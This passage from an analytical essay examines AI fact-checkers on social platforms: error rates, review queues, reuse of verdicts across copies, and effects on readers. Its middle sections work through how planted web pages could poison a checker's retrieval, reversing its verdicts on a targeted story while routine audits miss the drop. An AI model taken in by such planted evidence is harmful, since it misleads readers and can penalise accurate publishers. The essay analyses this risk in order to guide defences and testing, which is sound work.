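The result changes if the platform checks only posts that users have questioned. Wack and Warren found that, among posts X users asked Grok about and received a clear verdict on, Grok rated 48.6% false. If that were the true share, about 94% of the same checker's flags would be right. Grok makes mistakes, and Perplexity's model agreed with only 79.8% of a sample of Grok's "false" verdicts, but the share of questioned posts that are false is almost certainly far above 5%. Questioned posts may also be harder to judge, which would raise the checker's error rates.

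### A poisoned story and the average

Now suppose someone plants pages supporting one false story, and posts repeating it make up a tenth of the false posts. Suppose also that the planted pages reverse 75% of the otherwise correct verdicts on these posts, which is about the average success rate when Wu and colleagues planted five passages among ten.

| Posts | Before the attack | After the attack |
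|---|---|---|
| Targeted story: false posts caught, of 5,000 | 4,500 (90%) | 1,125 (22.5%) |
| Other stories: false posts caught, of 45,000 | 40,500 (90%) | 40,500 (90%) |
| All false posts caught, of 50,000 | 45,000 (90%) | 41,625 (83.25%) |
| Correct verdicts, of 1,000,000 | 947,500 (94.75%) | 944,125 (94.41%) |

Detection of the targeted story falls by 67.5 points. The story accounts for only a tenth of the false posts, so overall detection falls by 6.75 points. Accuracy over all posts falls by about a third of a point. If the story made up 1% of the false posts, overall detection would fall from 90% to 89.3%, and the platform might never notice.

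A routine audit could easily miss the attack. A random sample of 1,000 posts would contain about 50 false ones. The checker would catch about 45 of them before the attack and 42 after it, and chance alone often moves such a count by two or three. An operator would learn more by grouping posts by the story they repeat and measuring the checker's performance on each large group separately. Wei and colleagues also want researchers to look beyond detection accuracy to the risk across the whole information ecosystem.

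The 75% reversal rate comes from offline tests in which the planted text nearly always reached the model. If the attack reversed only 30% of the verdicts, the checker would still catch 63% of the posts repeating the story and 87.3% of all false posts. That is much less damage, but an attacker would presumably choose a story where even this much damage mattered, such as a rumour about voting just before an election.

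### False posts left alone and true posts flagged

When poisoning makes a checker miss a false post, the post stays up without a label and its author has no reason to complain. If the platform labels most other falsehoods, readers might take the missing label as a sign that the post is true. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which labelling some false headlines made people rate the unlabelled ones as more accurate.

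Planted evidence can also lead the checker to label true claims false. Suppose 9,500 of the true posts repeat the same accurate story. Without planted pages, the checker would wrongly flag 475 of them. If planted pages reversed 75% of its correct verdicts, it would flag 7,244 in total, or 76%. But the false positive rate across all true posts would rise only from 5% to 5.7%.

People whose posts are wrongly rated false would probably notice and could appeal, but the penalties may go beyond a label. Under Meta's rules outside the United States, pages and accounts that repeatedly share content rated false or altered lose reach and the ability to earn money for a time (*How fact-checking works*, 2025). A news outlet that kept reporting a true story could therefore face penalties if the fact-checkers relied on planted evidence.

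If Meta's software predicts that a post is misinformation, Meta may temporarily show it to fewer people before human fact-checkers review and rate it. The software's signals include user reports and comments expressing disbelief. An organised group could supply both without planting any evidence.

### Abstentions and the review queue

A checker that abstains can pass the post to a person. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this arrangement at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence, and people took over the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower. People judged 71.3% of these correctly, while the AI judged 60.5% correctly. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% with the AI alone to 89.3%.

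At the same rate of referral, about 146,000 of every million posts would go to human reviewers. The study's participants made about 25 ratings an hour, so judging each post once would take roughly 5,800 hours. At the study's average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, it would take about 32,000 hours. An attacker who could create conflicting evidence could lengthen the queue even without getting the verdict they wanted. While a post waits, the platform has to leave it up or restrict it, and either choice could be wrong.

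Referral also depends on the model being unsure when it is wrong. GPT-4o rarely abstained when Wu and colleagues gave it conflicting passages, so many poisoned verdicts might never reach a reviewer. Jain and colleagues instead ran their model 50 times on each sentence and measured how often it gave the same answer. This might reveal more doubtful cases, but they did not test it with planted evidence.

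### How one verdict spreads to other posts

Platforms often store a decision on one post and apply it to later copies. If a checker with a 5% error rate judged 10,000 copies of a true post independently, it would wrongly flag about 500. If the platform instead reuses the checker's first decision, there is a 5% chance that all 10,000 copies are wrongly flagged, and otherwise none are. The average number of errors is the same, but an attacker has to change only one verdict. If someone corrects that verdict, the correction can also be applied to every copy.

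Meta once took far too long to correct a moderation mistake. In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon criticising police violence. Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an image that Meta had mistakenly added to a "bank", a store of images that its software can find and remove automatically. The Oversight Board found that 215 users had appealed against removals of the cartoon and that 98% of the appeals had succeeded. Meta still left the image in the bank until the Board took up the case.

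A human reviewer made the original mistake, which concerned Meta's content rules rather than a fact-check. But a model's wrong verdict could spread in the same way if a platform stored and reused it.

Meta said in its reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2023), that more of its teams would probably adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This pauses action on a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals so that staff can review them again. Meta declined to publish error rates for individual banks, arguing that the figures would give an incomplete picture.

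Appeals are much less useful when a platform has approved a false post. Meta also keeps banks of acceptable content to protect copies of that content from removal. If a false post were added to one of these banks by mistake, its author would have no reason to appeal.

Matching software can cause errors even when the first verdict is right. After the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, a fact-check label was correctly applied to a doctored photograph in which Secret Service agents seemed to be smiling. Meta's software then put the same label on the genuine photograph, as Kaplan (2024), the company's head of global policy, acknowledged in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*.

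Meta generally does not extend labels to posts that make a similar claim in different words, because a small change in wording can make a false claim true. Language models could match posts by meaning and catch more repetitions, but they often confuse related claims. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) examined 420 cases in which models had wrongly judged whether an earlier fact-check applied to a post. In about 65% of them, the model had judged the fact-check relevant because it shared a topic with the post, such as vaccination.

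### What AI verdicts do to readers

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experiment on readers, though it tested ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old. The experiment showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, some could choose whether to see them, and some saw fact-checks written by a person.

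ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. Its answers did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. Among people who had to see the answers, belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false was 12.75 percentage points lower than among people who saw no fact-checks. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about was 9.12 points higher. These differences come from only six headlines, so their exact sizes may not apply to others.

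The human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points. But they always gave the right verdict and stated whether the publisher was trustworthy, and participants weren't told that a person had written them. The comparison therefore shows the value of clear, correct verdicts more than any preference for human fact-checkers. DeVerna told PsyPost that the version of ChatGPT in the study was "now outdated".

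He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, ran two experiments with GPT-5.1 and live web search. They built one chatbot that used left-leaning news sources and another that used right-leaning ones, and told both to cite fact-checking sites where possible. The chatbots were correct about 80–91% of the time, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline. The 705 participants rated their trust in headlines on a five-point scale before and after talking to a chatbot. The table gives the average change in trust.

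| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a correct verdict raised it. Wrong verdicts on false headlines had a smaller effect, so an attack that discredits true news might change readers' minds more than one that supports a false story. But the researchers did not randomly assign the chatbots' errors, so the headlines with wrong verdicts may have been unusual in other ways.

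These results also suggest roughly how the poisoned story in the earlier example might affect readers. If a chatbot called the story false 22.5% of the time and true the rest of the time, the first experiment's figures imply that average trust in the story would rise by about 0.17 points. If 90% of the chatbot's verdicts were correct, trust in the story would fall by about 0.66 points.

In the two studies, uncertain verdicts on false headlines had opposite effects on readers. Belief in the headlines rose when ChatGPT 3.5 gave an uncertain answer, but trust in them fell when GPT-5.1 gave a verdict of "unverifiable". The wording may explain the difference, because ChatGPT often began by saying that a story was possible. A platform should therefore test the wording of abstentions before showing them to readers.

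### Whether relying on AI weakens judgement

In its 2026 *August AI Risk Briefing*, NewsGuard announced a new study finding that using AI as a fact-checker "can hinder thought". The announcement did not name the study, which may be *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), an MIT Media Lab experiment presented at a conference in 2026.

Sixty-seven people judged news pictures and headlines in three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and then judged new items without help. The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items fell by 15.3 points from the first session to the last, with nearly all the decline on fake items. About a quarter of the participants felt they were improving, according to MIT News' *The consequences of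 relying on AI for accurate news*.

The evidence that people lost a skill is weaker than it appears from these figures. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues accept that tiredness within a session may explain part of the larger drop. No comparison group did the same tasks without AI, so the experiment can't separate the chatbot's effect from boredom or harder items.

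The researchers also removed the six items that the chatbot had misjudged in advance, so the study measured dependence on a checker that was nearly always right. Participants who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. Following the chatbot helped them here, but it could do harm if the chatbot's evidence were poisoned.

### Reviewers who see the model's answer

Human reviewers can miss a model's mistakes because its output can mislead them too. Jain and colleagues tested this by showing crowdworkers different parts of the AI rater's output on the 280 low-confidence sentences. Without help, people were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had judged wrongly. Seeing the AI's evidence, reasoning and judgement raised the first figure to 86% but significantly lowered the second. With only the search results and selected quotations,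 the figures were 79.3% and 64.0%, so the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

When raters reviewed the low-confidence sentences with this evidence, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% without it. Once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

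Other experiments also found that explanations can mislead. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues) found that models' explanations helped 80 crowdworkers check claims, except when the explanations were convincingly wrong. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more and miss some of its errors, while retrieved passages made them rely on it less, sometimes too little.

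These findings suggest that platforms should show reviewers the evidence before the verdict, or show the evidence alone. People do read evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI verdict on each claim and two passages they could open in the same window. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this study, 64% of them opened both passages for every claim. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which people clicked on external links only 22–28% of the time.

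Poisoning weakens this safeguard, because the reviewer may be reading the same planted passage that misled the model. Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names, and participants tried to guess how reliable the sources were. Reviewers should therefore at least see who published each passage and when. None of these experiments used planted evidence, and the participants were not platform moderators working to a quota.

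### When an imperfect check may be better than none

The strongest argument for automated checks is that many posts would otherwise get no check. Of the posts that Wack and Warren studied, 84.4% had no Community Note, not even one hidden from the public. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post that displayed a note. Grok can also confirm that a post is true, which human systems rarely do. Wack and Warren cite earlier research in which "true" and "mostly true" ratings made up only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts. In He, Horne and Nevo's experiments, a correct confirmation raised trust in a true headline by about one point.

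Automated checks may also influence people who distrust journalists. In an experiment described by the LSE USAPP blog (2025), Republicans saw simulated posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump. The experiment suggests that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce their engagement with such posts. Some of the statements were true, so less engagement would not always mean better judgement.

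Whether the benefits outweigh the errors depends heavily on which posts the system checks. In the example of a million ordinary posts, the checker made more wrong flags than correct ones even before anyone poisoned it. If a wrong flag did as much harm as a correct one did good, the platform would be slightly better off without the checker. Among posts that users had questioned, the same checker would make about 17 correct flags for every wrong one. Answering users' questions is therefore much easier to justify than automatically checking every post.

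A proper test would randomly assign stories to an immediate AI check, a human check once it was ready, an AI check that a person later reviewed, or no check. Randomising whole stories instead of single posts would stop a verdict in one group from spreading to copies of the same story in another. Independent experts would later decide which stories were true. Researchers would compare how many people saw each story before a correct verdict appeared, what readers believed afterwards, and how many true posts each method flagged.

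Li and Bakker came closest to such a test when they compared AI and human notes on the same posts, but they measured the notes' ratings rather than their truth or what readers believed. The test should also report results for each story, since an average could hide failures on the stories that attackers targeted. Researchers could include poisoning without misleading the public by running the AI checks on an archived copy of the web with planted pages added, and showing the verdicts only to volunteers who would learn the truth afterwards.
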